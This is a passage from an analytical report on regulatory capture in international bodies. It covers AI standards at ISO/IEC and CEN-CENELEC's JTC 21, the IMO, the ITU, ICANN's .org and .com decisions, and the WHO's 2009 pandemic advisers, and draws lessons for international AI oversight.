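Grynspan has enough votes, but either of two permanent members could block the appointment. Nusseibeh has fewer supporters but has gained ground since the previous poll, in which three permanent members were opposed. The ballots are secret, so the public doesn't know which countries are objecting or why. A group of Republican lawmakers has urged the Trump administration to veto Grynspan over alleged views on abortion. Massoud (2026), in *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*, reports that the American ambassador told candidates without enough support to step aside.

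The candidates differ on AI. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat, wants governments to regulate it like nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), and claims to be a very good friend of President Trump. Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that AI is too complex to govern globally, and recommended working with leading companies to get some minimum guarantees. Every candidate knows that any one of five governments can end their campaign, so they have a reason to avoid proposals that any of the five would strongly dislike, though these opinions may be sincere.

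The choice of the next Secretary-General could affect the scientific panel. Its members' terms end in February 2029, and a Secretary-General who takes office in January 2027 for the usual five years would recommend their successors. The United States could not stop the panel with its one vote in the General Assembly, but in the Security Council it can veto any candidate for Secretary-General it does not trust to recommend the next panel's members. China and Russia have the same power.

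## Who gets their way when international technical standards are written?

Governments compete openly for the top jobs in UN agencies, but companies have more influence over technical standards, which specify how a product should work or how to test it. Companies that hear about a draft early and can send staff to several national committees have a large advantage, even though dozens of countries vote and none can impose a text alone.

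### How a draft becomes a standard

The two largest standards organizations are ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), which covers electrical technology. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN or the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Each body runs "mirror committees", where companies, academics and others agree on the country's position. A standard usually goes through five steps:

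1. A member proposes it. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of the committee's members who vote agree and at least four or five promise to send experts.
2. A working group writes a draft. National bodies nominate the experts, but the experts speak for themselves, and their employers usually pay for their time.
3. National bodies comment until they reach consensus. This doesn't require unanimity, only that no important group keeps opposing the draft on a major issue.
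4. National bodies vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count.
5. ISO or the IEC publishes the standard, after a second vote if the text has changed substantially.

Standards are voluntary, but laws can make them hard to ignore. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. The EU goes further. The European Commission says it asks European standards bodies to write a standard in support of a law, reviews the result, and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it is good enough. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company selling hiring software can ignore the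 standard, but it must show in another way that it obeys the law.

### Why European companies did better than American ones

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied who wins contests over international technical standards, surveying more than 2,000 companies and holding more than 200 interviews. They write in their summary of the book, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), that conflicts were common, especially between American and European interests, but that governments played little part in them.

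In their chapter on ISO and the IEC, *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, Büthe and Mattli argue that the procedures reward countries whose companies get involved early, before anyone contests the draft. This favors countries with a clear hierarchy of standards bodies. In Germany, DIN can tell manufacturers about a new proposal and settle their disagreements at home. In the United States, hundreds of organizations write standards, and ANSI coordinates them only loosely. As a result, they found, European companies had more influence than American ones.

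Suppose a German and an American pump maker each want their own test method in a standard. The German company spends €20,000 sending an engineer to the first meetings, and its method goes into the draft. The American company hears about the project two years later and spends €200,000 on lobbying. To block the draft, it now has to persuade more than a quarter of the voters to reject a text that most voters have already accepted.

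European countries also have many votes at ISO while the United States has one, which might explain the result more simply. But Büthe and Mattli found that American companies did better in accounting, where the United States had a single dominant standard setter and several European countries did not. This makes it less likely that Europeans won at ISO only because they had more votes, although the surveys depend on companies' own accounts of their influence.

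Organization and early information can therefore matter more than money, as Lall also argued about the Basel Committee. But a win for the German pump maker is not necessarily capture, because the public may be equally safe with either test even though the American rival loses.

Governments may also matter more now than they did in 2011. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* finds that China has greatly increased its participation and leadership at ISO and the IEC.

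### Company employees at the International Maritime Organization

Companies can also gain influence in organizations whose members are governments. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that writes safety and pollution rules for ships. In 2018 the anti-corruption group Transparency International warned that governments could appoint shipping company employees to their IMO delegations, and that these employees had dominated some delegations. They could determine their government's position without having to follow any conflict-of-interest rules or code of conduct, according to Offshore Energy's *TI* (2018).

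The study also criticized the influence of a few flag states, the countries where owners register their ships. Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas together had 52% of the world's commercial fleet and provided 43.5% of members' contributions to the IMO, which depend mainly on fleet size. Darby (2018) reports in *Watchdog Has 'Serious Concerns' Corporate Conflicts of Interest Could Stall Climate Progress* that these states compete to offer the lowest taxes and regulatory costs.

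These five countries have only five of the more than 170 votes at the IMO, but many IMO treaties take effect only when countries with a set share of the world's shipping, often between 35% and 50%, have ratified them. The five could have blocked a treaty that needed 50% by not ratifying it, because all the other countries together had only 48%.

Outsiders struggled to see who was responsible for a decision at the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Transparency International's *Governance at the International Maritime Organisation* (2018) says that the IMO decided by consensus, rarely voted, and did not normally record individual delegates' positions in its meeting reports. Journalists could not name speakers without permission. A citizen might therefore never learn that a shipping company's employee had spoken for their country.

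Transparency International showed that the IMO was vulnerable to capture, but not how far company delegates had changed its rules. The warning came in April 2018, at the start of talks that ended with an agreement to cut shipping's emissions to at most half their 2008 level by 2050. Many countries wanted deeper cuts, but an organization fully controlled by shipowners would probably not have set that target. The Marshall Islands, a country threatened by rising seas, had campaigned for a strong target even though a private company in Virginia runs its ship registry.

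### Facial recognition at the ITU

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, from leaked documents, that Chinese companies were proposing surveillance standards at the ITU. The companies included the equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom. The proposals covered facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. One aim was to let different companies' systems work together, according to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019).

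Camera compatibility is a normal subject for a technical standard, but Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) reports that campaigners said these draft facial recognition standards read more like policy recommendations. Mehwish Ansari of the human rights group Article 19 said the ITU's standards meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts" (Hi-Network's *Chinese tech companies to shape UN standards on facial recognition* (2023)).

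Western companies were often absent too. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* says that their focus on other bodies, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, left China an opening at the ITU. Chinese companies did not need help from the ITU's head, who was Chinese at the time, to submit proposals to meetings that few critics attended.

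The news reports are good evidence of an attempt to influence standards but weak evidence of capture. They describe proposals and do not show that the ITU adopted these drafts, or that any government bought different cameras because of them. ITU standards are voluntary, although developing countries adopt them as policy more often than others do, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*.

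### Who writes AI standards?

ISO and the IEC write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) reports that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups.

The European committee, JTC 21, belongs to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It writes the standards that support the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement. It does not publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who appeared to take part:

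| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, which usually had one each. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry was in the majority but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical work. It also said that the committee had more than 200 experts, so the campaigners had missed at least 57 of them.

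JTC 21 then surveyed its own experts and, according to the European Commission, found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. Both counts could be correct if many consultants described themselves as independent. Companies other than consultancies account for only 38% of the people the campaigners found. Whether industry has a majority may therefore depend on whom the consultants work for, which they do not have to disclose publicly.

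Head counts are also a poor measure of who does the work. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the committee's work and at most five write the standards. Civil society groups can join the European working groups, and a small-business organization leads the one on risk management. But the groups the EU funds to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment have no vote on the final text.

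### A dispute over the meaning of risk

Early influence at ISO can carry over to Europe, as one dispute shows. When JTC 21 needed a standard for quality management (the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems within the law), ISO and the IEC already had one for AI, called 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it.

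ISO/IEC 42001 covers risks to the organization, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a hiring program unfairly rejects older applicants. A company thinking about its own risk might weigh the chance of a lawsuit against the money the program saves. Under the AI Act, the harm to the applicants matters even if nobody sues.

The Commission ruled 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this was not capture, because the companies did not get the change they pushed for. However, the argument delayed the start of work on the new standard by more than a year.

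JTC 21's other standards were late too. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and an extension. In October 2025 the two bodies decided to skip the final vote on delayed standards that win approval in the earlier public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. The committee addresses comments from the consultation only in the next version of a standard. If critics without a seat on the committee find a serious flaw, companies could therefore still use a first version that contains it.

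EN 18286 came out in July 2026. It took legal effect on October 14, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). As of October 21, it was the only finished standard for the AI Act. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, so their developers still relied on the Code of Practice.

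On November 25 the EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, ruled on Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint about the process. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) found no maladministration by the Commission and said that the Commission reviews standards meaningfully before approving them. But the Ombudsman suggested ways to make the standards bodies more transparent.

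### Did companies cause the delay?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the digital omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. Some people told Corporate Europe Observatory that they suspected large technology companies of deliberately delaying the standards.

The evidence is thin. The standard delayed by the dispute over 42001 was still the first to be finished, so the dispute does not explain why the others took even longer. Adam Leon Smith's *What happened* gives more ordinary reasons for the delay, including the complexity of the subject, limited resources, and the need for consensus in one of Europe's largest and most diverse standards committees.

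### Many delegations, few companies

A company with offices in several countries can join each country's mirror committee, so national delegations are not always independent checks on that company. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations to JTC 21. One expert described hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, then realizing that "they all have the same line manager." A delegation's leader has to present the position its national committee agreed on, which limits this influence, but the leader may have helped shape that position.

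The voting rules make it much easier for such a company to stop a standard than to impose one. If 30 countries vote on an ISO draft, eight votes against are enough to block it. A company with an independent 20% chance of winning over each delegation would have a 24% chance of blocking a draft that everyone else supports. To pass a draft that everyone else opposes, it would need 23 votes, which is practically impossible.

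Consensus rules can also protect the public. Opponents of ISO/IEC 42001 did not need a majority to stop the companies from simply carrying it over into European law. Companies also do not always gain from deadlock. The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply whether or not the standards were ready, so companies had a reason to want the standards finished. Lawmakers weakened that incentive when they postponed the rules because standards were missing.

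The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. The researchers Yeung and Shaw want it to use this power for politically disputed digital standards, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

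## Did keeping the internet out of a UN agency prevent capture?

Keeping the internet out of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, made it harder for governments to jointly take control of it, but others could still capture it. Companies, technical experts, civil society and governments share decisions about the internet's core systems, an arrangement known as multistakeholder governance. Its supporters fear that a UN agency would hand control to states that want censorship. Its critics say it already favors American companies and also gave the American government control until 2016.

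### What there is to control

Nobody runs the internet from one place, but computers need three things in common to find and understand each other:

- **Names**, such as wikipedia.org. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit in Los Angeles, decides which general endings exist and signs a contract with the organization that runs each one.
- **Addresses**, the numbers that identify devices. ICANN gives large blocks of them to five regional registries, which share them out among network operators.
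- **Protocols**, the rules for exchanging data. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of them. Anyone can join its mailing lists, and it looks for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes.

Besides its work on radio frequencies, satellites and standards, the ITU helps poorer countries get connected and has some involvement in internet policy. A report by the ITU (2026) lists five standing resolutions on the subject, one of which covers its role in managing domain names and addresses.

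This dispute is mainly over whether governments should be in charge, not simply whether oversight should be central or distributed. ICANN is a central body for names, just as the ITU would be, while the five address registries are closer to a network.

### The split in Dubai

In December 2012 governments met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how telephone networks connect across borders. Russia, China and several Arab states backed a proposal to give governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses, but withdrew it after strong opposition. European telephone operators had also suggested that firms sending large amounts of data, such as Google, should pay for its delivery, and Google campaigned publicly against the conference.

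The final text was milder. It included articles on network security and spam, and a non-binding resolution said that all governments should have an equal role in internet governance. Opponents worried that a government could use the spam article to justify reading and blocking political emails.

Of the 144 countries entitled to sign the treaty, 89 did so in Dubai. The United States, Britain and most EU countries refused. The signatories included Russia and China, but also democracies such as Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. Many governments resented having less say than the United States over a system their citizens used every day.

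Winning a majority at the ITU did not let these countries impose new rules on the others, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. A coalition that captured the ITU would therefore have had limited power over the United States, but it could have had more influence in countries that look to the ITU for technical advice.

Governments can also censor the internet without the ITU's help. China blocked foreign websites long before 2012, and Russia passed a law in 2019 that helps it control traffic at its borders. Keeping the internet out of the ITU denied such policies international approval but did not stop governments from imposing them at home.

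### The end of the American contract

Until 2016 ICANN managed the internet's central records of names and addresses under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to approve every change to the master list of domain endings. No other government had this power. Objections grew after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, and the following year the United States announced it would give up its role.

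A dispute over .xxx, a proposed web address ending for pornographic sites, shows how American influence could work. ICANN's board decided in 2005 to negotiate a contract for .xxx. American conservative groups complained, and the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay. ICANN rejected .xxx in 2007, but an independent panel found in 2010 that ICANN had not applied its own rules neutrally, and ICANN approved .xxx in 2011. Other governments had also objected, so the Commerce Department may not have caused the rejection, but ICANN had a special reason to listen to the US government because it held ICANN's contract.

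The contract expired on October 1, 2016. Senator Ted Cruz and other opponents had warned that this would help Russia, China and Iran gain control of the internet. No such takeover followed. The American government kept some influence because ICANN is still subject to Californian and federal law.

### ICANN's defenses against capture

ICANN's new rules replaced American supervision with powers for an "Empowered Community" of five groups. They represent organizations with an interest in general domains, managers of country domains such as .de, the address registries, individual users, and governments. Together they can:

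- remove individual directors or the whole board;
- reject the budget and strategic plan;
- veto changes to ICANN's most important rules;
- take the board to an independent panel whose decisions are binding.

Government officials cannot be voting directors. Governments can give the board formal advice, but the board can reject it.

Removing the whole board requires support from at least four of the five groups. This rule is much better at protecting an honest board than at allowing a captured one to be removed. Suppose a captor has an independent 20% chance of controlling each group, as in the earlier model of five regulators. It then has only a 0.7% chance of controlling the four groups needed to remove an honest board, but a 26% chance of controlling the two needed to block the removal of a board it has already captured.

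The five groups may not be independent either. A large technology company can take part in several of them through its domain business, its networks and a friendly government. But registries want to charge more for domains and users want to pay less, so they have a reason to watch each other.

### Who would have gained from the sale of .org?

The strongest test of these defenses came in November 2019, when the Internet Society agreed to sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The Internet Society is a nonprofit that supports the IETF and promotes multistakeholder governance. The best-known users of .org include charities and campaign groups.

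Five months earlier, ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices, although most of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. Ethos's advisers included Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive until 2016. His role looked like a revolving door, but nobody has shown that he influenced the decision on prices.

Ethos and its investors could have gained a great deal. The registry charged about $10 a year for each of roughly 10 million names. Ethos promised to limit price increases to an average of 10% a year for eight years, which would still have let the price reach about $21. At that price, annual revenue would have grown from about $100 million to $210 million if nobody had given up a name. The Internet Society would also have gained by replacing income that depended on a single business with a large endowment.

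Each customer would have paid only about $11 more a year, the kind of small, widely shared loss that Stigler thought people rarely fight. But nonprofits were already organized, and many objected on principle to investors owning .org. They also feared that a profit-seeking owner might be quicker to suspend a campaign group's website after a complaint from a government or company.

ICANN could block the sale because its contract with the registry required ICANN's consent to a change of control. Members of the US Congress questioned the deal, and in April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who had legal authority over ICANN because it was a California nonprofit, urged ICANN to reject it. Two weeks later, ICANN's board refused consent, citing the registry's change from a nonprofit to a business answerable to investors and the $360 million of debt the deal would have placed on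 the registry.

The Empowered Community did not have to use its formal powers, so the case does not show how well they work. Public pressure and Becerra probably mattered more. A UN agency would normally have legal immunity from a state official like him, which protects it from its host government but also removes a check on it.

The sale failed, but the price limit did not return. In 2022, more than three years after ICANN decided to remove the limit, an independent review panel partly upheld a complaint by Namecheap, a company that sells domain names. The panel found that ICANN had broken its own rules in how it made the decision.

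### A better case for company influence

Verisign, which runs .com, did better than Ethos. In 2020 ICANN let it raise its wholesale price by up to 7% a year in four of every six years. ICANN received about 9,000 comments, most of them critical. The price rose from $7.85 in 2020 to $10.26 in 2024. Verisign also agreed to give ICANN $20 million over five years for work on internet security.

Verisign wanted this change and benefited from it, while people with established .com addresses could not easily move. But the Commerce Department had already agreed to the price increases in 2018, under a separate agreement with Verisign that stayed in force after the handover. ICANN also argues that it is not a price regulator. The evidence supports a suspicion of capture, but it does not show how much of the change was due to Verisign's influence rather than the Commerce Department's decision or ICANN's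 view of its own job.

At the IETF, a large company can gain influence by using a protocol before it becomes a standard. Google built a protocol called QUIC into its browser and servers, then brought it to the IETF. Few organizations could have tested a new protocol on that scale. But engineers from other companies made major changes before the IETF published the standard in 2021, and faster connections helped users as well as Google.

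The address registries show how a network can fail at its weakest point. In 2021 AFRINIC, the registry for Africa, tried to take back millions of addresses from the company Cloud Innovation, saying it had broken the terms on which it received them. The company denied this and sued. Courts in Mauritius, where AFRINIC is based, temporarily froze the registry's bank accounts, and for several years AFRINIC had no working board. Cloud Innovation had a right to defend itself, and AFRINIC had serious problems of its own, but one company's lawsuits helped paralyze the body that distributed addresses to a whole continent. The other four registries carried on, but African networks could not simply switch to one of them.

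### New IP and the choice of forum

Critics of American dominance could also try to move technical work to the ITU. In 2019 Huawei, with support from other Chinese organizations, proposed that the ITU develop "New IP", a new design for the protocols that carry data across the internet. Huawei argued that future uses such as holographic calls would need faster and more reliable connections. Opponents feared that the design would help network operators identify users and cut them off.

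The IETF answered in 2020 that engineers could adapt existing protocols and that a parallel effort would duplicate its work. The ITU did not adopt New IP. Huawei was already active at the IETF, so its choice of the ITU, where governments have more influence, looks like forum shopping. But the IETF was also defending its own position, and companies that had invested in existing protocols had a commercial reason to agree.

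New IP met much more organized resistance than the facial recognition standards that Chinese companies proposed at the ITU, partly because another institution already did the same job and had experts ready to respond.

### From the UN review to Doha

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly finished a twenty-year review of its goals for the information society. Gahnberg's *From Commitments to Practice* reports that the review reaffirmed multistakeholder governance and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The forum brings governments, companies and others together to discuss policy, but it cannot make binding decisions.

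States that wanted a larger role for governments got a compromise. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* describes how the forum is asked to set up a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders".

The argument returned to the ITU in November 2026, when its members met in Doha to set its four-year priorities. Some wanted to reopen negotiations on the treaty that had divided them in Dubai, while others wanted to end the review of it, as CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports. Other proposals concerned internet identifiers and the security of the domain name system. The EU opposed both another conference like Dubai and any substantive revision of the treaty, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026).

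Of the 179 countries that attended the Doha conference, 158 signed its final documents. That is a much higher share than in Dubai, although countries can sign such documents with reservations. CircleID reports that the ITU did not explain in its closing announcement what happened to the disputed internet proposals. Only authorized users could open the provisional texts, so outsiders could not check who had won.

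AI was also in dispute. Canada and the United States proposed an ITU resolution on AI in *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), and members adopted one that year. By 2026 the American position had changed. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution* describes a US proposal to prohibit ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. The proposal would also have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the term President Trump told the UN in September that his government would use (AFP, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026).

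Gibson (2026) reports in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that the priorities agreed in Doha include secure and interoperable AI, technical standards, and training for developing countries. They do not include AI regulation or ethics. The United States may therefore have got at least part of what it wanted, but the ITU's existing work would also explain the omission. The EU, for example, supported AI work only within the ITU's mandate.

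The American proposal was open diplomacy, not evidence of capture. But a state that keeps a subject out of an organization does not need to capture the organization's decisions on it. If the proposal succeeded, leading AI developers would benefit because one fewer international body could support rules governing them.

### Has the American position prevailed?

Alexander judges that the United States has won the dispute over internet governance overall, and that the subject is becoming less prominent. There is good evidence for this. New IP failed at the ITU, the UN review endorsed the multistakeholder model, and ICANN has joined the ITU's development arm as a non-state member.

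But Alexander was the chief career official managing the ICANN handover for the US government, and so has a stake in its reputation. The article also appeared a week before the Doha conference ended. Proposals to expand the ITU's role were still arriving that month, including an African one on how to review the telecommunications treaty, so the disagreement had quieted but not ended.

A US victory does not rebut the criticism that American interests had too much influence in the first place. American companies supported the same side. USCIB, a US business group, backed the American candidate to lead the ITU in 2022 and welcomed the limits US negotiators placed on changes to one of the ITU's internet resolutions. This may mean that business and the public both benefited from an open internet, or that government and business were protecting a system that favored them. ICANN appears able to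 resist a company, as in the failed .org sale, but the .com price increases suggest that it does not always do so.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

As with the internet, a few American companies have much of the expertise in AI, the technology changes quickly, and governments disagree about whether a UN agency should be involved. Open technical groups could probably write better methods for testing AI models than diplomats could, and rival experts could challenge a method that favored one developer.

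The comparison fails when a regulator has to restrain someone. Network operators adopt a common protocol because it lets them reach everyone else, so if nine operators adopt it, the tenth has a strong reason to join. But if nine AI developers delay their models for three months to complete a safety test, the tenth can gain customers by refusing.

Voluntary adoption also limits the damage from capture at the IETF, because operators can ignore a protocol that serves only one company. But an AI company could ignore a good safety rule just as easily if the rule were voluntary. An AI oversight body modeled on the IETF would therefore be hard to use against the public but would have little power to protect it.

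ICANN is a closer model for a regulator because it can enforce its contracts. A registry that breaks them could lose its domain, and it would gain little from setting up a rival internet that most people could not reach. AI developers do not depend on a central list like ICANN's, but they do need advanced chips and access to large markets, which governments control through export rules and national laws. An international AI body that relied on either for enforcement would depend on the United States, China or the EU to carry out its decisions, even if it gave governments no more formal power than ICANN does.

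## Does public scrutiny protect a central body better than scattered ones?

The sale of .org needed ICANN's consent, so the charities, journalists and California attorney general who opposed it could concentrate on one board. Supporters of a central AI body can argue from cases like this that a single organization is easier to scrutinize, because it has one agenda, one set of records and one head to question, and its decisions affect enough people to make news. If ten regulators share the same work, few reporters will follow all ten. However, a central body can keep a secret from everyone at once, as the World Health Organization (WHO) did during the 2009 flu pandemic.

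### Why influence works best in private

Levine and Forrence (1990), in *Regulatory Capture, Public Interest and the Public Agenda*, link capture to how little the public sees. Voters need time and money to find out what a regulator is doing and to organize against it, which gives the regulator "slack", or freedom to depart from what informed voters would accept. Officials can use slack to please a future employer, but it does not guarantee capture, because some use it to pursue their own idea of the public interest. Slack shrinks when the press or a rival politician puts the issue on the public agenda.

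Suppose a lenient decision would earn an official a job worth an extra €200,000, while exposure would cost the official €1 million in lost career earnings. If the official cares only about money, any chance of exposure above 20% is enough to deter leniency, and moderate scrutiny could provide that. But if a developer would offer ten times as much for a decision that applies worldwide, the official would profit even if exposure were certain. Whether a central body is better protected therefore depends on whether its extra visibility outweighs the larger rewards developers would offer its officials.

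Somebody also has to act on what the public discovers. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish two ways for legislators to supervise an agency. Legislators can use "police patrols", routinely inspecting the agency's work, or "fire alarms", giving citizens and interest groups ways to complain and stepping in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that the US Congress prefers fire alarms because they take less of its time and point it to problems that voters care about.

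Companies can sound the alarm too, and they often notice a rule they dislike sooner than the public notices that one is missing. Hall and Miler (2008) add that researchers know much less about which legislators decide to intervene.

It is also unclear who would act on a campaign group's complaint about international AI oversight. In a network of ten national AI institutes, each country's legislature could question its own institute, but none could question the whole network. A central body would answer to an assembly of diplomats, including some from the governments the group was complaining about.

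### Quiet and noisy politics

Pepper Culpepper's 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011) explains that in all four countries, managers of large firms got the rules they wanted, often against substantial political opposition. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians and reporters deferred to the managers' expertise.

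Managers also sat on the committees that wrote the rules. In 1997 a former chief executive chaired a Dutch committee on corporate governance that included companies, pension funds and the stock exchange but no unions. Companies largely ignored its 40 voluntary recommendations. The managers still achieved their main aim, which was to keep their defenses against takeovers, even though self-regulation appeared to have failed.

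Executive pay was different because voters cared about it. In Switzerland, anger over managers' pay after the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001 led to a national vote on limiting executive pay. Business opposed the proposal, but 67.9% of voters accepted it in 2013 (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*).

Culpepper defines an issue's "salience" as its importance to the average voter relative to other political issues. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they often use press coverage as a substitute. According to Good Authority, Culpepper argues that politicians also use the press to work out which issues matter to voters. Press coverage is an imperfect measure because the result can depend heavily on which outlets researchers choose, as it did in the counts of capture in AI news.

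Publicity can also help business. Morgan and Ibsen cite a study of German banks that campaigned publicly against EU capital requirements. The banks persuaded other companies and unions that strict rules would reduce lending to small firms, and the EU loosened the requirements. An AI developer could make a similar public argument about jobs.

Companies may find it harder to turn stories about capture itself to their advantage. In survey experiments with 27,673 people in six countries (Culpepper 2021), news coverage that connected bank scandals to political capture shifted support for financial regulation most consistently. The experiments measured opinions, not whether governments changed any rules.

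### The WHO and the 2009 flu pandemic

In April 2009, health authorities detected a new H1N1 flu virus in Mexico and the United States. On June 11, after consulting an emergency committee, WHO director-general Margaret Chan declared a pandemic. Several European governments had "sleeping contracts" to buy vaccines, which took effect once WHO declared a pandemic. One estimate put the industry's vaccine profits that year at $7–10 billion. The virus turned out to be milder than many experts had feared, and governments were left with large stocks of unused drugs.

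WHO refused to name the members of the emergency committee, saying it wanted to protect them from outside influence. A month before the pandemic declaration, it had removed from its website a phrase describing pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO said the phrase had been an error and that its official definition had always depended on how far a disease spread. Critics suspected it had made a pandemic easier to declare in order to help vaccine makers.

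Three inquiries followed:

| Inquiry | Access | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of legislators from 47 countries | Public hearings and a visit to WHO, but no committee names | Serious lack of transparency |
| The BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Interviews, published declarations and company marketing material | WHO had not disclosed its advisers' ties to industry |
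| A review committee that WHO appointed | Internal documents and interviews with staff, advisers, companies and critics | No evidence of commercial influence, but poor handling of conflicts of interest |

In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, a report for the Council of Europe, the British legislator Flynn (2010) reported "grave shortcomings" in how transparently authorities had made decisions. Flynn wrote that WHO would not release advisers' names, so research into their interests depended entirely on investigative journalists.

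In *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, the journalists Cohen and Carter (2010) found a possible conflict of interest that predated the pandemic. In 2004 WHO had published guidance telling countries that wanted to use antiviral drugs in a pandemic to stockpile them in advance. The journalists reported that Roche, which made one of the drugs, was paying the expert who wrote that guidance for lectures and consulting at the time. Two experts who wrote other parts of the document had also received money from drug companies. All three said that WHO had asked people at its meetings to declare their interests, but WHO did not publish any declarations with the guidance.

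WHO published the names of the emergency committee's members in August 2010, after the pandemic was over. Of the 15 members and one adviser, six had declared interests, which *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* (Sukkar, 2010) lists in detail. Five had links to the drug industry, and the sixth was a consultant to an airline association. For three of those five, the declared money or contract work involved only the expert's institution. WHO said none of these interests was serious enough to exclude anyone.

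The review committee's final report found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to (WHO, 2011). It also found that WHO had waited for undeniable evidence of spread in several regions before declaring a pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to enrich vaccine makers. The committee thought public health officials' preference for erring on the side of safety explained the response better.

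The review was not entirely independent of the people it was judging. Cohen and Carter reported that 13 of its 29 members came from the roster from which WHO chooses emergency committees. One of them chaired the H1N1 committee and resigned from the review before it finished. But the review had access that no outsider had, and it criticized WHO for keeping the committee members' names secret.

The evidence does not establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's test. It shows that some advisers had links to companies that profited, but not that those companies pushed WHO to change its decision. One adviser told Sukkar that the emergency committee never gave advice on vaccines or drugs, but this is only a partial defense because a declaration alone could trigger the contracts. The 2004 guidance is more concerning because its author was taking money from a company that would benefit. Still, an expert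 without that payment might have given the same advice, since planners then feared a bird flu that killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections.

### What exposure changed

WHO released the names in 2010 because it had always planned to do so after the pandemic, not because the pressure forced it to. The larger change came after the review recommended publishing experts' identities and relevant relationships when WHO proposed to appoint them. In 2022 WHO listed the members of its monkeypox committee before their June 23 meeting, in a notice reproduced in India Education Diary's *IHR Emergency Committee regarding the multi-country outbreak of monkeypox* (2022). According to WHO's *Emergencies*, the organization now publishes a statement after every emergency committee meeting.

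This is good evidence that scrutiny can improve a central body's procedures. One reform also applied to a system that covers almost every country. The case is weaker evidence that scrutiny prevents capture, because nobody has shown that companies influenced the old committee or that they have less influence over the new ones. Exposure also came too late to affect the decisions. The journalists reported on the antiviral guidance six years after WHO published it, and on the emergency committee a year after the declaration.

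### Do regulators expose one another?

Supporters of a network can reply that other regulators notice problems sooner than the press does, because they have the expertise to recognize a weak decision and can compare it with their own. The case of the flu drugs weakens this argument.

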